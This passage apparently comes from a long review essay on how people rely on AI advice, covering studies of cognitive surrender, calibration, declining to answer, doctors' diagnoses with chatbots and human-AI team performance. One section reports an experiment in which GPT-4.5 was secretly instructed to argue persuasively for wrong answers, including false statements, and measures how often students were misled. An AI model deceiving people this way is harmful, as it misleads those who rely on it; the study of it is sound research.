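That choice also makes the follow rate harder to interpret, because it covers only people who had decided to ask the AI. Shaw defends the design in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026). He argues that a ready-made AI answer on a page can't replace a real chatbot that people are free to ignore, because only a real chatbot shows who asks for help and what they do with it. The design is more realistic, as he says, but people who consult the chatbot may be more trusting or less sure of themselves than people who don't,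 so the follow rate may not apply to everyone.

Shaw and Nave also divided up the attempts on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted 73.2 per cent as surrender because the person followed the wrong answer, and 19.7 per cent as offloading because the person rejected it and solved the puzzle. In the remaining 7.1 per cent, people rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong. These labels describe processes that the researchers did not observe. A participant who read the chatbot's explanation closely and found it persuasive counts as having surrendered, while one who ignored its answer and did all the work alone counts as having offloaded. The tally also leaves out cases where people accepted a right answer without thinking, although these fit the definition of surrender.

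The experiments directly measured errors of commission, which researchers on automation bias have studied for decades. To show surrender, an experiment would need evidence of how much people scrutinized the answer, such as whether they tried the sum themselves before accepting it. It would also help to use wrong answers that people rarely think of. If many participants accepted that the ball costs 30 cents, their own intuition would be unlikely to explain why.

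### Assistants that are always wrong

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and most participants had no way of finding out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an assistant that is wrong more often. Students first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5 and could change their answers. Hidden instructions determined which answer the model defended. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. All the students were told that the adviser might be wrong.

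In the first experiment, students learned the right answer after each conversation. At the end, 95 per cent of those whose assistant had always been right accepted its answer to the fifth question, compared with 61 per cent of those whose assistant had always been wrong. In the second experiment, students did not learn the right answers, and the acceptance rates were nearly the same, at 90 per cent for the assistant that had always been right and 89 per cent for the one that had always been wrong.

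These rates are high partly because the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40 per cent of students in the first experiment would have switched answers by chance. The third experiment, with 420 students, was therefore a harder test. The last question was one the student had answered correctly, with 95 per cent confidence on average, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer.

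| Students who gave up a confident right answer after a conversation (per cent) | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the right answers along the way | 67 | 21 |
| Did not learn them | 38 | 48 |

The difference between 38 and 48 per cent could be due to chance, so a bad record probably did not make the assistant more persuasive. But students with no feedback did not become warier of the assistant after it had misled them four times. They noticed some of its errors, since in the earlier conversations they gave in to false claims less often than to true ones, but resisting a false claim did not lead them to treat the assistant as less reliable the next time.

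Students who received feedback became more selective without any payment, so feedback may account for much of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which combined feedback with payment. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing. Someone who takes a chatbot's career advice may never find out whether it was good.

But it would be misleading to call all of this surrender. A typical conversation had about six messages, and in around half of the conversations across the study, the person deciding asked probing questions. Other students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message that named one answer as correct. Of these students, 17 per cent gave up their right answer, compared with 42 per cent of those who had a conversation. If students had simply deferred to an AI, the bare answer should have worked almost as well. Most of those who changed their minds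 seem to have needed an argument. Many probably examined the assistant's reasoning but failed to see what was wrong with it, and more effort alone might not have helped them.

Some errors are harder to defend than others. One question asked about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, a puzzle with the same structure as the lily pads. When the model was told to defend the wrong answer, it conceded in 54 per cent of conversations, but it almost never conceded when defending a right answer. Jones and colleagues had also told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make false statements. Their results therefore show how well an assistant can mislead people when it is told to, whereas ordinary assistants make mistakes without instructions to defend them.

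### Is this ordinary deference?

Ganapini and colleagues accept Shaw and Nave's findings but regard surrender as the same epistemic deference that people have always shown to confident doctors and colleagues. They expect that participants would behave much the same way if a confident human adviser gave the same answers, and that trust would also predict who deferred to the human. Shaw and Nave's experiments included no human adviser, so they cannot rule this out.

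Shaw told Wharton Executive Education that a human expert knows one field and is not always available, whereas AI answers questions on every subject at any time. Human advisers also express doubt, which prompts people to evaluate what they hear, while AI shows few signs of it. These differences could make people defer to AI far more often and far less carefully than to human advisers. But they don't show that deferring to AI involves a new psychological process, and some human advisers sound as certain as AI does.

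Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisers in their fourth experiment. Participants discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them learned the right answers. The researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor". After the conversations, people agreed with the AI's assigned answer 83 per cent of the time and with the human's 65 per cent of the time. A perfect record also raised acceptance more for AI advisers than for human ones. On the last question, 90 per cent accepted the answer of an AI that had always been right, compared with 55 per cent for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

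This shows that people followed an AI more readily than an ordinary person, but it doesn't test Ganapini and colleagues' prediction. The human advisers were not experts, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. The AI's messages were about four times as long and used mathematics far more often. Even when defending the right answer, the humans made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for the AI. People may have followed the AI because it gave better arguments.

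A fair test would give people identical advice and vary only whether they believed it came from a person or a machine. Data from Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues come close to this test, and the label made little difference. This supports Ganapini and colleagues. On present evidence, surrender looks like an old habit that AI makes easier, and the case for a distinct System 3 remains weak.

Ganapini and colleagues also object that more and more AI works in the background, so consulting a chatbot is becoming unrepresentative of how people encounter it. This limits how far the results apply but does not undermine them. More than a billion people use chatbots, and researchers have much better evidence about the effects of asking an AI than about the effects of AI filtering information unasked.

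### When not checking is reasonable

Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational". They say that deferring to a system can be the best policy when it is more accurate than its user, as it may be in assessing risks from large amounts of data. Shaw told Dolan that the key issue is calibration, meaning knowing when AI is helping a person think and when it is doing the thinking for them.

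This concession makes the word "surrender" awkward, because it then covers both sensible reliance and carelessness. A person who knows that a chatbot nearly always solves short puzzles has good reason to accept its answer to one. Shaw and Nave's participants may well have believed this, and nothing in the first two experiments indicated that this chatbot was different. They also had little to lose. Even though half the chatbot's answers were wrong, people who had it in the first experiment got slightly more puzzles right on average than people who worked alone. When people in the third experiment were paid for right answers and told how they were doing, they became more selective, as sensible people would.

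On the other hand, these answers were easy to check. Adding 10 cents to $1.10 takes a few seconds and shows that the chatbot is wrong. Good reasons to trust a source don't justify skipping a quick check that would catch an error, especially if the error could be serious. Whether someone should check depends on what they know about the AI's reliability, how hard the check is and how serious a mistake would be, and the follow rate doesn't account for any of these.

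Shaw advises people who want to preserve their skills or critical thinking to form their own answer first and then use AI to challenge it. This is sensible for practising a skill, but it may not prevent errors, since Agudo and colleagues found that judging first gave people little protection when the AI was wrong.

### Doctors with flawed advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, though less often than inexperienced ones. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists,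 the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ordinary reference sources and optional recommendations from the chatbot GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot.

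Doctors who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for doctors who received some flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The second group also chose the right leading diagnosis less often, in 76.1 per cent of cases compared with 90.5 per cent. Only half of their cases contained errors, so the errors probably lowered performance in those cases by more than these averages suggest.

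The 14.0-point gap and the 14.3-point drop in Shaw and Nave's first experiment measure different things. Shaw and Nave compared wrong advice with no advice, whereas Qazi and colleagues compared flawed advice with correct advice, so the 14.0 points also include the lost benefit of correct advice. The equivalent gap in Shaw and Nave's experiment was 39.5 points. The trial shows that the quality of a chatbot's advice affects trained doctors' diagnoses, but not that the doctors would have done better without it. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

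A trial in real clinics found less sign of doctors copying AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the help of a chatbot called PreA. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and they did not differ significantly in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in that setting, but weaker evidence about what doctors do with bad advice. If the chatbot mostly agreed with them, their notes would look much the same whether they checked its advice or not.

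Doctors may be able to check more selectively if they know which advice to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers averaged ratings from three models made by different companies. Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher. The traffic light gave them a second opinion on each case as well as a reminder to be careful. It may work less well on real mistakes than on planted ones, because models from different companies can make the same mistake and give a wrong answer a green light.

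## Confidence and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Someone who can't remember what colour uniform a team wears in a film can guess or say "I don't know". Choosing between the two takes metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) divides metacognition into monitoring (judging how well one knows something) and control (deciding what to do next, such as answering or looking it up).

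An AI could change the answer a person has in mind, their confidence in it, or the confidence they need before they answer at all. Suppose someone answers only when they are at least 50 per cent sure. If an AI raises their confidence from 30 to 76 per cent, they will start answering even though this 50 per cent threshold hasn't changed. If they are still only 30 per cent sure but answer anyway because the AI has put an answer in front of them, their threshold has dropped. They stop saying "I don't know" in both cases, so we can't tell which happened by counting how often people say it.

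### Calibration

People are well calibrated when their confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose a quiz player is 90 per cent sure of each of ten answers and gets six right, and is 50 per cent sure of each of ten others and gets five right. The player is overconfident by 30 percentage points on the first ten and perfectly calibrated on the other ten, so the average calibration error is 15 percentage points.

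Good calibration isn't enough to make confidence useful. A player who is 55 per cent sure of every answer and gets 11 out of 20 right is perfectly calibrated, but can't use that confidence to decide which answers to drop. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and counting how often the person was more confident in the right one. A score of 50 per cent is no better than chance, and 100 per cent is perfect.

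### Film questions that the AI got wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would tend to make up an answer. Some participants could get answers from the model Step 3.5 Flash, which was nearly always wrong. Everyone could decline to answer by leaving a blank or writing "I'm not sure", but a hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

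In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6 per cent. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in the second experiment anyone who asked saw one of three stored answers to the question. This time the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

Press reports combined results from different experiments. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reported that "I don't know" answers fell from 44 to 3 per cent, accuracy fell from 27 to 9 per cent and confidence rose from 30 to 76 per cent. The fall from 44 to 3 per cent comes from the second experiment and is the largest fall in the five experiments. The accuracy figures pool people who were not playing for money. The confidence figures come from the third experiment, the only one that measured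 confidence. In that experiment, "I don't know" answers fell from 17 to 1 per cent.

Reports also differ on how much confidence rose, partly because the paper describes the change in two ways. On a scale of 0 to 100, average confidence rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it, about two and a half times as high. Among people who won or lost money on each answer, it rose from 37.7 to 73.5, nearly double.

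AI also made people much more overconfident. Unpaid participants who worked alone had an average confidence of 29.6 and got 27.6 per cent of the questions right, a gap of 2 points. With AI, average confidence was 75.9 and only 10.0 per cent of answers were right, a gap of 66 points. People who declined to answer presumably gave low confidence ratings, but that can't explain much of the difference. Even if they had all rated their confidence at zero, the remaining answers in the group without AI would have averaged only about 36.

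### Advice on request and advice on display

The main difference between the last two experiments was that participants had to ask for the advice in one, while it appeared automatically next to every question in the other. In both, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", with a reminder of these rules at every question.

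| Advice | Money at stake | AI | "I don't know" (per cent) | Right (per cent) | Wrong (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | No | 31.7 | 27.8 | 40.5 |
| On request | No | Yes | 1.7 | 10.5 | 87.8 |
| On request | Yes | No | 40.7 | 26.9 | 32.4 |
| On request | Yes | Yes | 7.8 | 16.0 | 76.2 |
| Displayed | No | No | 34.5 | 27.1 | 38.4 |
| Displayed | No | Yes | 1.2 | 7.2 | 91.6 |
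| Displayed | Yes | No | 39.3 | 27.1 | 33.6 |
| Displayed | Yes | Yes | 7.1 | 14.3 | 78.6 |

Advice shown without a request reduced "I don't know" answers about as much as advice people requested. This is some of the best evidence for the System 0 proposal, which is about AI output that people encounter without choosing to. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who consulted the chatbot may have been more trusting than those who didn't. Such a difference can't explain the result here, because participants were randomly assigned to see the advice or not.

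This doesn't show that unrequested advice is as powerful as advice people want. Participants who had to ask for advice did so for 5.3 of the six questions on average when no money was at stake, so nearly everyone saw it in both experiments. The displayed advice also answered a question participants already had in front of them, as an AI Overview does, so the result may not apply to feeds. No group saw the advice only after answering, so the experiment doesn't show whether its timing mattered.

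### Ten cents for a right answer

When no money was at stake, a wrong answer cost participants nothing, so they had little reason not to guess. The payments changed that. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, the expected payment for giving it is:

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 cents

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.5, so people should have declined to answer whenever they thought they were more likely to be wrong than right.

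Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the payments would make people decline to answer more often, but that AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign that it did. When participants had to ask for advice and saw the payment rules at every question, the payments raised the rate of "I don't know" by 9 points without AI and 6 points with it. In the third experiment, participants were told about the payments only once, at the start, and the payments had no clear effect on how often they declined.

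Money made people rely on the AI less. In the fourth experiment, they asked for advice on 4.5 questions when money was at stake, instead of 5.3. In all three experiments with payments, people with AI got more answers right when money was at stake. Some may have looked up answers elsewhere, but the researchers did not record this. If many had done so, money should also have improved accuracy among people without AI, and in the last two experiments it did not.

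The AI's advice still cost people money. Based on the figures in the table, people with AI lost an average of 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 to 4 cents for people without it. Answering "I don't know" to every question would have cost nothing.

### Did the threshold move?

Marcoccia and colleagues used questions the AI got wrong to rule out the explanation that participants were sensibly relying on a good tool. But participants had no obvious way to know the AI was so bad at these questions, so relying on it may still have been sensible. Someone who thinks an AI is right three-quarters of the time should answer even when a mistake costs 10 cents.

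The paper suggests that people need less certainty before they respond when they have a fluent answer available. But average confidence with AI was about 75, well above the 50 per cent that the payments called for, so higher confidence could explain most of the fall in "I don't know" without any change in how much certainty people need. To test this, researchers would have to check whether people with AI decline to answer less often than equally confident people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit once they had an answer, or missed the usual signs that they should stop and think.

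The experiments show that the AI led people to miss questions they would have got right alone, and did not just fill gaps in their knowledge. When no money was at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5 per cent without AI to 9.2 per cent with it, so this happened on at least 18 of every hundred questions. People with AI did about as badly as if they had copied every answer. Under the researchers' marking scheme, one of the AI's 18 stored answers was right (a green turtle) and another arguably was (white uniforms with blue trim), so someone who always copied would score between 6 and 11 per cent. In the three experiments for which the paper gives separate accuracy figures, people with AI and no money at stake scored between 7 and 11 per cent.

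We can't conclude much about AI in general from the drop in accuracy, because the researchers deliberately chose an AI that gave bad advice. When they tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three failed on Monica's car but were often right about the other films. With a model like that, people who answered more questions would probably also have got more of them right. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right. There is no obvious reason they would be more cautious with a better AI, and if they aren't, the danger is in the few questions it gets wrong.

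### How well people judge their own scores

Outside help made people overconfident before chatbots existed. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil found in 2015 that searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. Marcoccia and colleagues say psychologists usually explain this as people confusing what a partner knows with what they know themselves. They also think a chatbot may cause more of this confusion than a search engine, because a search can turn up sources that disagree, while a chatbot gives one definite answer.

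The film experiments measured something slightly different, however. Fisher and his colleagues studied what people thought they knew themselves, whereas Marcoccia and colleagues asked how confident people were in an answer that had often come from the AI. People can be confident in an AI's answer without believing they knew it all along.

In the first study in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people answered 20 logic problems from the American Law School Admission Test and had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once per problem. On average, they got 13.0 right but estimated that they had got 16.5.

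The second study does not support that headline. It had 452 participants, offered a bonus for accurate estimates and included a group without AI.

| | Estimated score | Actual score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount, so they overestimated themselves about as much with it as without it. They also told their right answers from their wrong ones about as well, with discrimination scores of 62 per cent with ChatGPT and 61 per cent without.

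People with ChatGPT may have misjudged the AI more than themselves. Before the first study began, participants expected to get 16.0 problems right with its help, close to their estimate afterwards. They thought ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7, but it averaged 13.7. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, although the correlation was weak and they had rated their own knowledge.

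Without ChatGPT, weaker performers were worse at judging how they had done, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues estimate that this pattern largely disappeared when people used ChatGPT. Scores also clustered around ChatGPT's own, so there was less difference in performance for people to misjudge.

These results are easier to reconcile with the film experiments if we consider the AI's accuracy. People's average confidence was about 76 with an AI that was nearly always wrong about films, 77 with Shaw and Nave's chatbot, which was wrong about half the time, and roughly 85 with ChatGPT, which got 68 per cent of the logic problems right. The tasks and participants differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that confidence depends only loosely on how accurate the AI is. If so, a poor AI makes people badly overconfident, while a good one may not change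 their calibration much.

Fluency is one possible reason. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) suggests that instant, fluent answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to check their thinking. This fits Thompson's work on the feeling of rightness.

### Long answers and "I'm not sure"

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how an answer's wording and length affect people's confidence in it. They asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model had answered a question correctly. The questions were trivia or difficult multiple-choice items, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

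A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, which researchers can use to measure its confidence, but users normally see only the text. The models' internal confidence was a fairly good guide to whether they were right, scoring 75 to 78 per cent for distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59 to 60 per cent, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

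The researchers then worded the models' answers as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. The shortest answers had about nine words and gave no reasons, while the longest typically had 64 to 115. People were much less confident in answers worded as "not sure". They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Length may therefore have helped the AI advisers in the study by Jones and colleagues, because the AI advisers' messages were about four times as long as those of human advisers.

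Steyvers and colleagues next looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, with "not sure" for low confidence and "sure" for high. In these cases, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They simulated this from existing responses, because no group used a model whose wording matched its confidence throughout.

However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39 per cent. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one.

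Showing uncertainty can therefore improve people's judgement of an AI, not just reduce their use of it. Whether their decisions improve depends on how they can act on that uncertainty. The multiple-choice task made people pick an answer, but they could have benefited from being free to decline. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, labelling 50 answers "sure" and 50 "unsure", and that 40 of the sure answers and 10 of the unsure ones are right. Under the payment rules of the film experiments, someone who followed every answer would get 50 right and 50 wrong, and earn nothing. Someone who followed only the answers labelled "sure", and otherwise said "I don't know", would get 40 right and 10 wrong, and earn $3.

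This works only if the AI expresses more doubt about answers that are more likely to be wrong. A fixed notice that AI can make mistakes, shown under every reply, doesn't help people tell good answers from bad ones. At best, it lowers their confidence in all of them. The traffic lights that helped doctors handle flawed ChatGPT recommendations were more useful because they changed from case to case.

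### When the AI declines to answer

Developers can also let an AI withhold advice altogether. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects people's response to the advice they do get. They analysed the choices of 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as picking a credit card or a retirement plan. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. One group got advice every time. The other group learned beforehand that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the first six decisions they saw only the words "No advice available". Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

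The effect depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. Among the 30 per cent or so who rated their financial skills highest, 53 per cent switched to the AI's recommendation if it had sometimes been silent, compared with 38 per cent if it had always given advice. Among everyone else, the figures were 68 and 73 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy made no clear difference to how they reacted.

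The AI's silences seem to have stopped the self-rated experts from losing interest in its advice. When their first choice was poor, those who always got advice accepted it 57 per cent of the time early on and 41 per cent later. Among those whose AI was sometimes silent, acceptance rose from 61 to 67 per cent. This group also made more good final choices, although this finding was exploratory. The AI's advice was always sound in this experiment, so accepting it could never make a choice worse. With a less reliable AI, the same willingness to accept advice could do harm.

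Wolczynski and colleagues argue that the silences made the AI less tiring to use. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6), but the researchers estimate that this accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance.

The AI in this experiment withheld advice at random, so people couldn't use its silence to judge which questions were hard. An AI that withheld advice only when it was likely to be wrong would protect people from some bad answers and might also show them where to be careful. Participants also had to choose an option every time, so the experiment can't show whether people become more willing to say "I don't know" when the AI does.

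## Whether people decide better or worse with AI

Whether AI improves a decision depends partly on what counts as a good one. Suppose a man with early prostate cancer asks a chatbot whether to have surgery. He decides accurately if he is right about which treatment gives him the better chance of survival. He is well calibrated if he is as sure of this as the evidence warrants. He can give reasons if he can defend the choice to a doctor who disagrees. The decision reflects his own aims if it follows from how he weighs a longer life against the side effects.

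AI can improve a decision by one of these standards and worsen it by another. The man may follow the chatbot, get the survival odds right and still be unable to say why surgery is better. The chatbot's advice may also be based on the assumption that he wants to live as long as possible, whatever the side effects.

Independent thinking doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Someone who copies "5 cents" from a chatbot gets the bat-and-ball problem right without thinking, while many of Meyer and Frederick's participants reflected and still answered 10 cents. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's stuck to their own when a more accurate AI disagreed. Evidence that people think less when they use AI therefore doesn't show that they decide worse, and higher scores don't show that they are thinking.

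Most experiments measure accuracy, because researchers can mark the answers against a key. But in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies and found that they defined effectiveness inconsistently. The System 0 authors worry about cognitive colonization, and for that worry it matters most whether a decision reflects a person's own aims. Puzzles can't test this, because their correct answers don't depend on what anyone wants. Researchers could instead ask people about their priorities beforehand, then see whether choices made with AI fit those priorities better or worse than choices made alone.

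### How accurate the AI has to be

Suppose people get a share *u* of questions right without AI. With access to AI, they get a share *a* right when the AI is right and *b* when it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability *p*, their average score with access is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. This is higher than *u* when:

*p* > (*u* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, *u* was 45.8 per cent, *a* was 71.0 and *b* was 31.5, so the threshold is:

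(45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 0.36

Access to the chatbot would have raised the average score if the chatbot had been right on more than about 36 per cent of the puzzles. People scored 45.8 per cent alone, so even a chatbot slightly worse than its users could have helped them.

This suggests that people used the chatbot with some judgement. If they had copied its answers on a random selection of puzzles, each copied answer would have changed their chance of being right from 45.8 per cent to *p*, and the threshold would have been exactly 45.8 per cent. A lower threshold means that they tended to ask the chatbot when they would have been wrong alone, or that they rejected its wrong answers more often than its right ones. They did follow right answers more often than wrong ones, so "surrender" exaggerates what they did as a group.

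For Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the same formula gives a threshold of 31 per cent for the control group and 53 per cent for people who got rewards and feedback. The rewarded group did much better without AI, so it needed a more accurate chatbot to benefit. Both figures are rough, because each person solved only one puzzle alone. Nave told Wharton Executive Education that a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". With such a system, *b* equals *u* and the threshold is zero.

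The calculation assumes that people rely on the AI to the same extent however accurate it is. In the study by Jones and colleagues, this was roughly true of students who never learned the right answers, but those who did learn them became warier of a bad assistant. If people copied everything, *a* would be 100 and *b* would be 0, so the threshold would equal *u*. Copying everything would therefore make people more accurate whenever the AI is more accurate than they are.

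The formula also holds only if all errors are equally harmful. If mistakes on the questions the AI got wrong were ten times as harmful as mistakes on the others, the threshold in the first experiment would rise from 36 to 85 per cent.

Finally, it assumes that people would do equally well alone on the questions the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong. Shaw and Nave ensured this by choosing at random which puzzles the chatbot answered wrongly. Real AI systems don't make errors at random. If they make them on questions people find easy, wrong advice can mislead more people who would have answered correctly alone, so the AI must be more accurate to be worth using.

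### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

People who do better with AI's help may still do worse than the AI alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls it "augmentation" when a person with AI outperforms the person alone, and "synergy" when the two together also outperform the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the outcome depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. Combinations tended to do worse than the better of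 the two alone at making decisions, and better at creating content.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that newer systems might work better with people. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) still found a loss with generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents search for experiments, read them and extract the results, which came to 1,955 from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

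If scores follow bell curves, a gain of 0.53 means a randomly chosen person with AI would beat a randomly chosen person without it about 65 per cent of the time. A deficit of 0.35 means a person and AI working together would beat the better of the two working alone about 40 per cent of the time.

The deficit is less certain than the gain because only 171 of the 1,955 results include a score for the AI alone. The benchmark is also slightly too high when the person and the AI are about equally good, because chance then partly determines which one scores higher. The averages combine speed, accuracy and creative quality, so they can't predict results in any particular office or hospital.

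People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, and people gained more from AI that explained its answers. Both findings are correlations across very different experiments. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Explanations may improve average performance without protecting people from bad advice.

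In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) reanalysed data from six clinical settings. In every one, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. In a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, people and AI together did better than either alone. Khosravi and Huo point out that an organisation already using AI sees how its staff do with AI, but not how the staff or the AI would have done alone on the same cases. It can therefore easily miss when the AI alone would do better. To find out, it would have to redo some of the work with staff alone and with the AI alone.

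### Trials with doctors

Trials in medicine show the same pattern with both older and newer language models. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), doctors with access to GPT-4 scored about the same as doctors without it, and GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either group. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors with AI came close to the AI's own score.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. The 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists in France, gave up to three possible diagnoses for each case. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers.

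| Score (per cent) | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| Everett and colleagues, a version of GPT-4 | 75 | 82 to 85 | 90 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37 | 58 | 77 |

The scores measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row. In the kidney trial, the AI group's accuracy rose from 25 per cent before the suggestions to 58 per cent after them. But doctors who worked alone got 37 per cent, so the benefit of AI was about 20 points, not 32. Doctors who knew they would see AI suggestions may have put less effort into their first answers.

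Studies that only compare people before and after they see AI advice should be read with caution. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, accuracy rose from 42 to 69 per cent among mid-career doctors and from 59 to 83 per cent among senior ones after they saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the doctors saw the same 40 cases twice, and some of the improvement may come from a second look or from weak first attempts.

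Beginners can also make very large gains with AI in randomised trials. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model got 78 per cent of diagnoses right, compared with 32 per cent for those without one. In one case of a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85 per cent of students with the model chose the right diagnosis, and none of the others did.

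Reviews of many studies find smaller average gains. Tretow and colleagues pooled 42 studies and found that language models improved doctors' diagnoses by 0.22 standard deviations, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found an average improvement of about 5 points in two trials that scored diagnosis and treatment together. Its estimate for a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, a range too wide to be of much use to a hospital.

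### Why a team can lose to the AI alone

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If a person follows the AI on a random share *r* of cases and their own judgement on the rest, the team's accuracy is:

*rp* + (1 − *r*)*u*

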